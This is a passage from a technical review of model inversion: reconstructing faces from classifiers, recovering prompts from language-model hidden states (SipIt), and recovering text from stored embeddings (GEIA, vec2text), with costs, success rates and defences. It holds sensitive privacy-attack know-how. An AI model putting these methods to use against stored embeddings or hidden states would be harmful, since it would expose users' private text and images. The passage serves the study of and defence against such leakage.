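These attacks mostly aim at class reconstruction because someone who steals a model gets its weights but no scores for anyone's photograph. The only available goal is therefore a high score for a chosen class. Struppek and colleagues add that the generator may be unable to produce anything close to a training photograph. Their generator draws whole heads with backgrounds, while the FaceScrub pictures are tightly cropped. The search would also work for input reconstruction, which Mahendran and Vedaldi did by matching a whole output.

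### Matching outputs or matching inputs

The main differences between the two families are:

| | Optimisation | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| What it minimises | Distance between outputs | Distance between inputs, over many training pairs |
| Access | Usually white-box | Black-box |
| Source of the prior | A penalty or an image generator | The auxiliary data |
| Work for each new output | Often hundreds of runs of the target model | One run of the decoder |
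| Unfamiliar inputs | Depends on the prior | Often distorted towards the training data |

The first row explains two results for HOG features that seem to conflict. Each paper's own method did best on the distance it was designed to minimise. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the features of each reconstruction with those of the original, and their search had an error of 28%, against 66% for the earlier method Hoggles. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the pictures themselves, and found the same two methods almost equal and well behind the decoder.

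Dosovitskiy and Brox found that, for AlexNet's higher layers, the search produced sharper pictures than the decoder but completely lost the original colours and positions. The decoder's pictures were blurred but kept both approximately. The search's pictures are sharper because it returns one candidate rather than averaging over the alternatives.

A small example suggests why colour disappears. Suppose an input consists of a shape s and a colour c, and the target model's output is (s, 0.01c). The output determines both, but colour affects it only weakly. If the true colour is 1 and the penalty is 0.01c², the part of the search's objective that involves colour is

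0.0001 · (c − 1)² + 0.01 · c²

The minimum is at c ≈ 0.01, which is almost no colour. An error in colour hardly changes the output, so the penalty determines the value of c. Without the penalty, the search would eventually reach c = 1, but colour would take about 10,000 times as many steps as shape. A decoder trained on input-output pairs learns to multiply the second number by 100. Its loss weights an error in colour as heavily as an equal error in shape, however little the colour affects the output.

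Something similar probably happens in AlexNet, where colour and position may affect the logits only weakly. A position error also greatly increases the decoder's loss, as in the example of the shifted zebra stripes, whereas a classifier's scores for an object may be nearly the same wherever it appears.

Direct optimisation handles unfamiliar inputs better than a decoder if its prior is generic. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted an abstract pattern that belongs to none of ImageNet's categories, and the reconstructions kept its distinctive features at every layer. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder, by contrast, badly distorted animals turned on their side. Direct optimisation loses this advantage when its prior is a generator, because it can then return only the kind of image the generator produces, such as faces.

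A decoder also works when the representation is not differentiable and so provides no gradient to follow. Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed images from local binary patterns, an older texture description of this kind, with an error of 0.38. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search could not invert these descriptions directly.

### When does training a decoder pay off?

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search took 60 seconds to invert the HOG features of one image on a CPU. A GPU was ten times as fast, which gives the 6 seconds per image that Dosovitskiy and Brox quote for the search. Their own decoder takes 5 milliseconds per image, so once trained it is 1,200 times faster.

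Those figures exclude training time. Assuming training takes 24 hours (86,400 seconds) and the decoder then saves 5.995 seconds per image, it would be faster overall after 86,400 / 5.995, or about 14,400 images. Search is therefore the better choice for inverting a single output. For a million leaked outputs, search would take about 69 days, and the decoder just over one day including training.

Searches have become faster since 2015. Struppek and colleagues' attack produces 200 high-resolution faces in about 5 minutes on one graphics processor, or 1.5 seconds each. At that speed, the same day of training would save time overall only after about 57,800 images. The comparison is loose because the 200 faces are all attempts at the same person. Reusing a public generator also saves time. A rival attack that fits a new model for every person needed 35 minutes to 2 hours per person.

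### Searches without gradients, and hybrids

White-box access makes a search more efficient, but some searches work without it. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) infers sensitive attributes of people in the training data using only queries to the model. As in the warfarin attack, the attacker already knows a person's other attributes.

For images, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time and observing how the score changes. A 64 by 64 greyscale picture has 4,096 pixels, so each step takes 4,097 queries, or about 1.2 million for 300 steps. Searching a generator with a latent vector of 512 numbers takes 513 queries a step, or about 154,000 for 300 steps. Yang and colleagues used nearly 200,000 queries to train a decoder that can then reconstruct any number of faces. The newer attacks by Li and colleagues and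 by Shou work without gradients from the target model, and the one by Kahla and colleagues works even when the model returns only labels.

Other attacks, such as C2FMI, combine the two families by using optimisation to refine a decoder's first guess. The decoder can supply the rough colour and layout that a search tends to lose, and the search compares its result with the wanted output at every step. A decoder never makes this comparison, and in Teterwak and colleagues' tests about half of the decoded pictures did not get the same label as the original. Attacks on text embeddings also correct a first guess in this way.

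Chen and colleagues' attack is also partly a hybrid, since it collects the target model's scores for public photographs, as decoder training does. The resulting generator is tailored to that one model. In Struppek and colleagues' tests, where the public photographs looked quite different from the private ones, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded for 5.72% of its pictures, compared with 13.11% for the plain method of *The Secret Revealer* and 88.46% for Struppek and colleagues' own attack.

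### Robustness and privacy in 2026

Recent work on optimisation attacks has examined what makes a classifier easy to invert. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, challenge the common explanation that a model leaks faces because it stores too much information about its training photographs. They ran Struppek and colleagues' attack with white-box access and counted how often a separate classifier recognised the right person in the reconstructed images.

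In one experiment, a classifier was trained on FaceScrub photographs that each had 97.8% of their pixels deleted. The attack still succeeded for 59.2% of its pictures, compared with 63.4% for a classifier of about the same accuracy trained on complete photographs. The attack found identifying features in the few pixels that remained, and the generator filled in the rest of the face. The deleted pixels themselves could not have been recovered, because the classifier never received them.

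In another experiment, they shuffled the labels, so that the classifier could succeed only by memorising each photograph. It reached 99.6% accuracy on its training data and 0.1% on new photographs, and the attack failed. After shuffling, each class contained photographs of many different people, so there was no typical face to reconstruct. The failure shows that class reconstruction doesn't measure memorisation, but it is weaker evidence about privacy than it appears, because other attacks may still expose the individual photographs.

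Torp and colleagues attribute leakage to *robust features*, the visible traits that survive small changes to an image. A classifier can also use *non-robust features*, which are patterns too faint for people to see. These patterns predict the label, but tiny changes to the image can reverse them. A model that relies on non-robust features can identify a person correctly while leaking little that looks like a face.

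They found support for this in existing defences. One defence, TL-DMI, uses the private photographs only to adjust part of a network already trained on other data. It reduced the attack's success from 88.2% to 19.0%, but changing each pixel by at most 0.0005 of the brightness range, about an eighth of one level in an ordinary image file, reduced the defended model's accuracy from 91.1% to zero. The undefended model still got 89.9% right under the same change. Across 18 models, accuracy on such altered images, together with ordinary accuracy, predicted leakage closely (a pseudo-R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). With four predictors and only 18 models, such a close fit needs testing on other models.

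To test the cause directly, they developed a training method that rewards non-robust features. It takes a photograph x of one person, finds a tiny change δ that makes the current model name someone else, y′, and then trains the model to treat y′ as the correct answer for x + δ. The full loss also keeps the ordinary term for the correct label y:

L(x, y) + λ · L(x + δ, y′)

They trained ten classifiers on FaceScrub, adding the extra term for a randomly chosen half. The attack succeeded for 84% of its pictures without the term and 6.5% with it. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, but it concerns one kind of attack on face classifiers, and the models trained with the term are easier to fool.

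Their theory excluded defences that disrupt the attacker's gradients. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, then showed that some of these defences had only defeated one configuration of the attack. They tested 13 kinds of model, made the search's steps ten times larger and replaced its loss. One replacement sets the target score at about 1.05. The gradient is then f_c − 1.05, where f_c is the current score, so it is still about −0.05 when the score reaches 1 and the search keeps moving.

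The success rates on FaceScrub, for classifiers built on ResNet-152, were:

| Target model | Standard attack | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Torp and colleagues' method | 5.8% | 5.8% |

NegLS and Trap-MID are among the defences that disrupt gradients. Under the strongest attack, a model defended with Trap-MID leaked more than an undefended model under the standard attack. Only the method that deliberately gives up robustness was unaffected, and Smith and colleagues regard it as an experimental tool rather than a practical defence.

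Robustness also predicted leakage better with the stronger attacks. Smith and colleagues fitted the relationship on undefended models and three defences, then applied it to models not used in the fit. The pseudo-R² was 0.598 with the standard attack and 0.740 with the stronger attacks and a different judging classifier. Even then, the typical error was about 16 percentage points, so robustness gives only a rough estimate of leakage and can't replace running the attack.

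The choice of classifier used to judge reconstructions matters more than that improvement suggests. Smith and colleagues tested the same reconstructions with an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. The ordinary classifier recognised 82.3% of the faces from the undefended model and 43.0% of those from the more strongly adversarially trained of two target models. The adversarially trained classifier recognised 46.3% and 90.1%, respectively. Each classifier recognised more faces from the model whose training was closer to its own, so these scores alone don't show which model reveals more. Teterwak and colleagues found that people preferred reconstructions from a robust classifier, but those were made with a decoder and showed particular photographs, not typical faces of a class.

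## How does a decoder differ from a network that is invertible by design?

Decoders and searches both work on models that nobody designed to run backwards. Architecture-based inversion instead requires a network built from reversible steps.

### The coupling step

The usual building block is a *coupling layer*. It splits its input into two halves, a and b, keeps a unchanged, and adds a function of a to b:

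(a, b) → (a, b + F(a))

With F(t) = t², the input (2, 3) becomes (2, 7). To reverse the step, the network squares the 2 again and subtracts the result, 4, from 7, which gives 3. Squaring has no inverse, since 2 and −2 both give 4, but the reverse step doesn't need one. F can therefore be any neural network, even one that discards most of its input.

Recovering the input exactly requires both numbers. Someone who has only the 7 cannot tell whether the input was (2, 3), (1, 6), (0, 7) or any other pair in which b = 7 − a².

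A coupling layer changes only half of the numbers, so the next layer swaps the roles of the halves. *PIE* (Beitler, Sosnovik and Smeulders, 2021) uses a version that also multiplies b by a second function s(a). The reverse step divides by s(a), so s(a) must not be zero.

### A classifier that keeps its whole input

*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) is an ImageNet classifier built from coupling layers in which F consists of three convolutions. Ordinary classifiers shrink their grids by pooling or skipping positions, which discards values. i-RevNet instead moves each 2 by 2 block of values into four channels at a single position, which halves the grid's height and width without losing any values. In one version, every layer has as many numbers as the photograph, 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528. A wider version adds channels of zeros at the start to make room for more features.

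The table compares both with a standard ResNet and with RevNet, an earlier design that uses coupling layers but also some steps that cannot be inverted.

| Network | Weights | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, constant size | 29 million | 26.7% |
| i-RevNet, wider | 181 million | 24.7% |

Invertible networks were therefore up to two percentage points less accurate than non-invertible ones with a similar number of weights, or needed about seven times as many weights to match ResNet's accuracy. Jacobsen and colleagues tried few settings and expected further engineering to narrow the gap.

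Running the constant-size network backwards from its last convolutional representation recovered ImageNet photographs with an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the computer's rounding error. For images of random noise, the error was 5 × 10⁻⁶. Unlike a decoder, the reverse pass uses no prior, so it reconstructs unusual inputs about as accurately as ordinary ones.

These results show that a network can classify well without discarding its input, which bears on the dispute over compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby began. i-RevNet still brings images of the same class closer together in its later layers, much as an ordinary ResNet does, which fits Goldfeld and colleagues' clustering explanation.

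Clustering makes some differences between images very small in the last representation. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly this representation responds to a slight change in each of 150,528 independent directions around a photograph. The 10,000 most sensitive directions accounted for 97% of the total squared response. A search that compares outputs would recover differences along the remaining directions poorly, as it did the weakly encoded colour in the earlier example. The reverse pass recovers these differences because it retraces the computation exactly.

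The classifier's scores, however, are not invertible. After the last convolutional representation, i-RevNet averages each channel over a 7 by 7 grid, which reduces 150,528 numbers to 3,072. It then replaces negative values with zero and computes 1,000 scores. Someone who has only these scores needs a decoder or a search to reconstruct the input, as with any other classifier.

### Inverting by repeated correction

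Coupling layers restrict how a network can combine its inputs. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, avoided the split by limiting how fast a layer's output can change. A residual layer computes

y = x + g(x)

A residual layer, which outputs x + g(x), has an inverse if the distance between g(x) and g(x′) is always at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed L below 1. Without such a limit, g(x) could equal −x, and the layer would output 0 for every input.

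There is no formula for the inverse, but a simple iteration finds it. The iteration starts with the guess x = y and repeatedly replaces the guess with y − g(x). If g(x) = x/2 and the true input is 2, then y is 3, and the guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625, with the error halving each time. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) applies the same method to self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, and notes that the iteration converges from any starting guess.

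Behrmann and colleagues enforced the limit by scaling down each layer's weights to a maximum strength c. The network's classification error on CIFAR-10 was 6.69% without the limit, 6.78% with c = 0.9, and 8.71% with c = 0.5. Reconstruction errors became invisible after 5 to 20 iterations per layer. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) also reports that 10 to 20 iterations were enough in most cases, although its experiments usually used 50 to 100.

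Without the limit, the iteration recovered MNIST digits but failed to recover CIFAR-10 images. A layer can have an inverse even if the iteration fails. For example, if g(x) = 2x, then y = x + g(x) = 3x. Dividing y by 3 recovers x, but the iteration's guesses move farther from x at every step.

### Normalising flows and masked convolutions

Many invertible networks are *normalising flows*, which people use to generate data. Training adjusts an invertible network so that it turns photographs x into random noise z with a bell-shaped distribution. Running the network backwards from new noise then produces new pictures. The network also assigns a probability density to any photograph:

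ln p(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det J|

The matrix J contains the rate at which each number in z changes with each number in x, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches the space around x. A flow is therefore a density model, like PixelCNN++.

Masked convolutions, which PixelCNN++ uses to hide later pixels, can also form invertible layers. For example, let y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + F(x₁) and y₃ = x₃ + G(x₁, x₂). The reverse pass computes x₁ = y₁, then x₂ = y₂ − F(x₁), then x₃ = y₃ − G(x₁, x₂). This sequential computation is slow for large images, as is sampling from PixelCNN++.

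### When part of the output is missing

Architecture-based inversion needs no second network or auxiliary data, and its only approximation is rounding. It requires the complete final representation and the model's weights, and the model's owner must have chosen an invertible design. An attacker can't impose such a design on an existing classifier, but can train a decoder for almost any model whose outputs they can collect.

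If part of the representation is missing, the reverse pass needs a substitute for it. Beitler and colleagues train an invertible network to split its output into a part z, which they keep, and a part r, which they discard. Training keeps r close to g(z), a prediction made from z, and the reverse pass uses g(z) in place of r. Like a decoder, this method relies on a learned prior. They used it to reduce MNIST digits from 784 numbers to 10.

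*Benchmarking Invertible Architectures on Inverse Problems* (Kruse, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with guaranteed inverses and networks that only learn to approximate one. In one test, the networks had to find the four settings of a jointed arm from the two coordinates of its tip. Many settings put the tip in the same place, so the correct answer is a distribution over settings. Some of the invertible networks output the two coordinates along with extra numbers for the information that the coordinates leave out. To propose settings for a given tip position, the researchers drew the extra numbers at random and ran the network backwards. In the other test, the networks had to work out how someone had thrown an object, given where it landed.

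The table shows how far each network's distribution was from the correct one, with lower values better:

| Network | Arm | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling layers, given the observation as an extra input | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| Invertible residual network | 0.713 | 0.084 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.037 | 0.049 |
| Mixture density network | 0.007 | 0.048 |

The mixture density network is a decoder with no inverse. It learns from input-output pairs to predict a distribution of inputs for a given output. It did best on the arm problem and almost as well as the coupling layers on the throw problem, so a guaranteed inverse gave no clear advantage when the output was incomplete. However, both problems have only four unknowns, and Kruse and colleagues point out that their mixture density network would become too slow with many more.

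### When rounding breaks the inverse

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a reverse pass can amplify the resulting errors. Suppose a computer stores the coupling layer's output (2, 7) as (2.01, 7). The reverse step then gives 7 − 4.0401 = 2.9599 instead of 3, so an error of 0.01 grows to about 0.04. If ten layers each multiplied the error by four, it would grow by a factor of about a million.

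Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, found that common invertible designs can amplify errors so much that the inverse fails in practice. In some cases, this made it impossible to generate samples from a normalising flow. Invertible residual networks limit the amplification in each layer to 1 / (1 − L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the layer's residual branch. This limit is 10 if L is 0.9, but the limits multiply across layers, so ten such layers could amplify an error by a factor of 10¹⁰. i-RevNet's tiny reconstruction errors show that a trained network need not amplify errors this much.

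Invertible designs can also require more computation. Jacobsen and colleagues report that i-RevNet took a third longer than RevNet, and *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) describes invertible networks in general as computationally demanding. That paper instead analyzes ordinary trained networks, computing the size of the region around a given input where they remain invertible.

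### Do ordinary language models have an inverse?

Language models are not designed to be invertible, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) that ordinary ones are almost surely *injective*, meaning that different prompts produce different hidden states.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a hidden state for every token. The model uses the last token's state in the final layer to predict the next token, and the theorem concerns this state. It applies to "decoder-only" transformers, the standard type of language model. "Decoder" in that name doesn't refer to the decoders used for inversion.

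The two dice from earlier show why injectivity is plausible. If a model computes a + b, four different rolls give the output 5. If it computes a + 1.37b, those four rolls give 6.48, 6.11, 5.74 and 5.37, and all 36 rolls give different results. Two different rolls can give the same result only if the weights on a and b have a ratio such as 1:1 or 2:3, and weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of hitting one of these few ratios. The argument works because there are only finitely many rolls. If a and b could be any real numbers, infinitely many pairs would fit each output.

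A transformer with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length also has finitely many inputs. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing, for any two prompts, weights that give them different states. They also show that gradient descent cannot map a region of possible weights into a set with no volume, so training almost surely preserves injectivity.

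The theorem assumes that the model's components are real-analytic, which excludes ReLU but allows common alternatives such as GELU. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The proof also treats weights as real numbers with unlimited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to other smooth training methods, but notes that the proof doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision training. Both are common, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to many deployed models.

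Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether different prompts produce the same last-token state in several trained models. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no matches among more than 343 billion pairs per model. These tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

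### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states without training a decoder. It needs the model's weights and the state of every token at one layer. In these models, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SipIt can work from left to right:

1. Choose a candidate for the first token and run it through the model.
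2. Compare the resulting state with the observed one.
3. If they differ, try another candidate. If they match, keep the token.
4. Repeat for the next position, with the recovered tokens in front of each candidate.

For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 640,000 trials. Trying whole prompts could take 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. SipIt saves further time by using gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

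SipIt searches for the input, like the optimisation methods in the previous section, but it picks each token from a finite list and can check each choice. It doesn't need a prior that favours plausible tokens, because only the correct token reproduces the state.

In a test on GPT-2 Small, SipIt exactly recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in a mean time of 28 seconds per prompt. Ten of the prompts were random token sequences. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds on average. An earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts recovered none.

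*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studied a different search on the same model. For each position, the method adjusts an artificial token embedding until it produces the observed state, then tests the real tokens nearest to it. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

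They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but their results suggest the extra steps also helped. With 2,000 steps and still 2,000 candidates, the method recovered about 84%. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of the new method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

Most errors involved common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings have many close neighbours. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, so the errors did little to protect the most sensitive parts of a prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski could also detect a wrong token without seeing the original text, because the token's state did not match the observed state. An attacker who has only a decoder and the text it produces cannot make this check.

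### How much rounding can the method tolerate?

SipIt's guarantee holds despite errors in the observed states, as long as each error is smaller than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens. In the dice example, weights of 1 and 1.0001 give a different result for every roll, but rounding to three decimal places makes some results equal again.

Rounding a model's weights is different from rounding the states it releases. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits, and SipIt still recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts. But an attacker who runs the same rounded model gets the same altered states, so this result doesn't by itself show that the method tolerates errors in the released states. Nikolaou and colleagues also state that rounding more than doubled the smallest distances between prompts. Their figures show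 this for all three models tested with 8-bit weights, but for only one of the three with 4-bit weights.

von Strauss rounded the states themselves in Llama 3 and Qwen models, using up to 100,000 texts. With 8 bits per number, no two prompts had the same last-token state. With 4 bits, a modest number did, mostly in the deeper layers. No algorithm can distinguish such prompts from that state alone.

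He also derives a condition under which rounding is harmless. If the states have d numbers and the closest two are a distance m apart, rounding every number to multiples of δ cannot make any two states equal as long as

δ < m / √d

For the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, and Nikolaou and colleagues report a smallest distance of 0.62 in their sample. Rounding is therefore harmless for those prompts if δ is below 0.62 / √4,096, or about 0.0097. Coarser rounding might also be harmless, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

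An attacker can introduce errors by running the model in a different number format from the one that produced the states. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two 16-bit formats on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. The average distance between the states they produced grew from 0.0021 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last, but never exceeded 1.3% of the states' size. An error of 0.93 would be more than half of 0.62, the smallest distance found between two prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that an attacker should match the original number format, but it doesn't show that SipIt would fail, because the figures come from different models and most prompts are farther apart than the closest two.

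### A unique answer can still be hard to find

The theorem concerns only the last token's state, but SipIt needs the states of all the tokens. With the last state alone, SipIt cannot check the first token before guessing the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from this state is possible in principle, but leave an efficient algorithm to future work. An answer can be unique and still be hard to compute. For example, the product of two primes determines both primes, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them when each is hundreds of digits long.

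Nikolaou and colleagues argue that any system that stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's text, and should protect those states as it would protect the text. Their experiments support this for systems that store every token's state, as the caches that speed up text generation do. The evidence is weaker for systems that keep only the last token's state.

The theorem does not cover outputs that combine or discard hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski say that their method applies directly to services that return embeddings from GPT-type models. But it needs the hidden state of every token, which a service that returns one pooled vector for a whole text does not supply. A similar proof might show that pooled vectors are also unique, but it would not show how to recover the text.

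Generated text reveals even less about the prompt. Many different prompts that end with "answer with yes or no" get the same reply, so nobody could identify the prompt from a single "yes". *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, a blog post about the paper, mentions thousands of social media users who posted ChatGPT screenshots as supposed counterexamples. Identical replies don't contradict the theorem, because the hidden states behind them can still differ.

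## How much can a decoder recover from a stored embedding?

SipIt recovers a prompt from the hidden states of all its tokens, but many systems keep only one embedding for a whole passage, face or stretch of DNA. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to answer questions from its documents can split them into passages and store an embedding of each in a vector database. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds their text to the chatbot's prompt.

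The database often belongs to another company. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted services that receive only the embeddings, search them and return the position of the best match. The text's owner then looks up the text in its own files. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) notes that some organisations may also store embeddings in place of text to satisfy rules on keeping as little data as possible. In genetics, *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) considers an institution that sends a partner embeddings of DNA so that the partner can train a model without receiving the sequences.

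Users' questions can be as sensitive as the documents. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) studies search systems for school homework, where pupils may mention a relative's illness.

All these arrangements protect privacy only if the embedding hides what it represents, and counting bits gives little reason to expect that. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a passage of 32 tokens takes at most about 480 bits. GTR-base, an open embedding model used in many of these experiments, returns 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits. That is about 50 times as many bits as the text, whereas the face classifier's scores had about half as many as the picture.

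### Decoding a sentence in one pass

Early attacks on text embeddings recovered only an unordered set of words. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, point out that without word order, "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" do not show who likes whom. They also found that such attacks mostly predicted stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). Their attack, GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack), generates a whole sentence.

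GEIA's decoder is GPT-2, a language model that reads each token as a list of numbers. GEIA puts the sentence embedding f(x) in front of the first token, as if it were a token itself. If the embedding has the wrong length, a fully connected layer converts it. Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the sentence's token at position i. This is the loss of Nash and colleagues' autoregressive decoder, with tokens in place of pixels. During an attack, the decoder receives only the embedding and writes the sentence one token at a time.

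Li and colleagues attacked five embedding models and scored the recovered words by F1, ignoring word order. F1 combines the share of predicted words that were correct with the share of original words that the decoder found. On short chat messages, GEIA scored between 53% and 63%, while the better of two earlier attacks scored between 37% and 41%. On sentences from Wikipedia, GEIA scored 34% to 37%, slightly above the earlier attacks. The Wikipedia sentences were longer and contained 46,567 different names, compared with 1,425 in the chat messages. For both datasets, the decoder had trained on sentences from the same source as the test sentences.

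A fluent language model can also supply plausible words that the embedding did not determine. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes a test for this. The test hides some words of a sentence and measures how likely the attacker's model is to fill in the original words rather than those of a similar sentence. It then repeats the measurement without the embedding, because only the difference between the two results can have come from the embedding.

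### Guess, re-embed and correct

GEIA never checks whether its sentence would produce the embedding it started from. Morris and colleagues added this check in vec2text, which looks for the text x whose embedding φ(x) is most similar to the stolen embedding e:

x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack works as follows:

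1. A first decoder, the inverter, turns e into a guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and receives its embedding ê.
3. A second decoder, the corrector, receives the guess, e, ê and the difference e − ê, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the main experiments.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the stolen embedding was (0.6, 0.8), and the embedding of the guessed text was (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity would be 0.96, and subtracting the guess's embedding from the stolen one would give (−0.2, 0.2). The corrector has learned from examples which changes in wording move an embedding in that direction. It needs no gradients from the embedding model, so black-box access is enough.

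To train the corrector, Morris and colleagues first ran the inverter on the embeddings of all the training texts. They then embedded the resulting guesses and trained the corrector to produce each original text from its guess. The corrector learns to make one correction, but the attacker can run it repeatedly.

Both decoders start from T5-base, a language model with about 220 million weights. T5 takes a sequence of tokens as input, so a small network expands each of e, ê and e − ê into 16 lists of numbers that T5 can process like tokens. With a 32-token guess, the corrector's input is 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 items long.

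The attacker can also follow several guesses at once. With a beam of eight, the decoder proposes eight corrections to each of eight guesses, and the attacker keeps the eight corrections whose embeddings are closest to e. Decoding a single text this way takes up to 64 queries a round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds.

In one example, the text named a German painter and glass artist, with his date and place of birth. The inverter wrote the first guess and the corrector wrote the rest:

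| Guess | Date of birth | Place of birth | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 1.00 |

The third guess lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the text exactly. The second guess had a similarity of 0.99 but gave the wrong day and town, so high similarity does not guarantee correct details.

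Most of vec2text's accuracy comes from re-embedding its guesses. In a test on 32-token texts, 50 rounds of correction with one guess at a time raised the share of exact matches from 1.5% to 52.0%. A corrector trained without the embeddings of its guesses reached only 4.2%. The first guess hardly mattered, since after 20 rounds vec2text exactly recovered 51.6% of texts when it started from the inverter's guess and 50.0% when it started from random tokens. In this respect, vec2text resembles the hybrids of decoding and search used on images.

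### What vec2text recovered in 2023

The next table gives the original results with 50 rounds and a beam. The OpenAI model is text-embedding-ada-002.

| Embedding model and text | Average tokens | Exact matches, inverter alone | Exact matches, vec2text | Token F1, vec2text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 0% | 92.0% | 99% |
| OpenAI, short web passages | 31.8 | 0% | 60.9% | 96% |
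| OpenAI, longer web passages | 80.9 | 0.6% | 8.0% | 84% |

Exact recovery fell sharply as passages got longer, although vec2text still recovered most of the words in the longer ones. The GTR-base decoders were trained on 5 million Wikipedia passages. The test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, which favours the attack.

Morris and colleagues also tested 15 collections of text from other sources. They exactly recovered 66% of Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens. For collections whose texts averaged more than 125 tokens, the token F1 was between 52% and 65%, compared with 34% to 40% for the inverter alone.

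An attacker may need only part of the text, such as a patient's name. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2text on hospital notes from a version of the MIMIC-III database in which other researchers had replaced the removed patient details with invented names. They kept the first 32 tokens of each note and selected notes that contained a name. Vec2text reproduced 26.0% of the notes exactly but recovered 89.2% of the full names. The inverter alone recovered 10.8% of the names.

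The attack also took little money or computing power. In 2023, OpenAI charged $35 to embed 5 million documents of 70 tokens each, and the slowest decoder took about two days to train on four graphics processors.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments and got slightly lower BLEU scores. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale up to 100. After one correction, the score was 49.4 for GTR-base, compared with 50.7 originally, and 40.8 for the OpenAI model, compared with 44.1. Zhou and colleagues describe later work that extended embedding inversion to other languages and found multilingual embedding models more susceptible.

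Published vec2text models had been trained on texts of at most 128 tokens. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) decoded embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts that averaged 304 tokens, to explore what embeddings represent rather than to attack a database. They used a small network to connect the embeddings to Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model than GPT-2 or T5-base, and trained it to reconstruct and summarise abstracts and to compare pairs of them.

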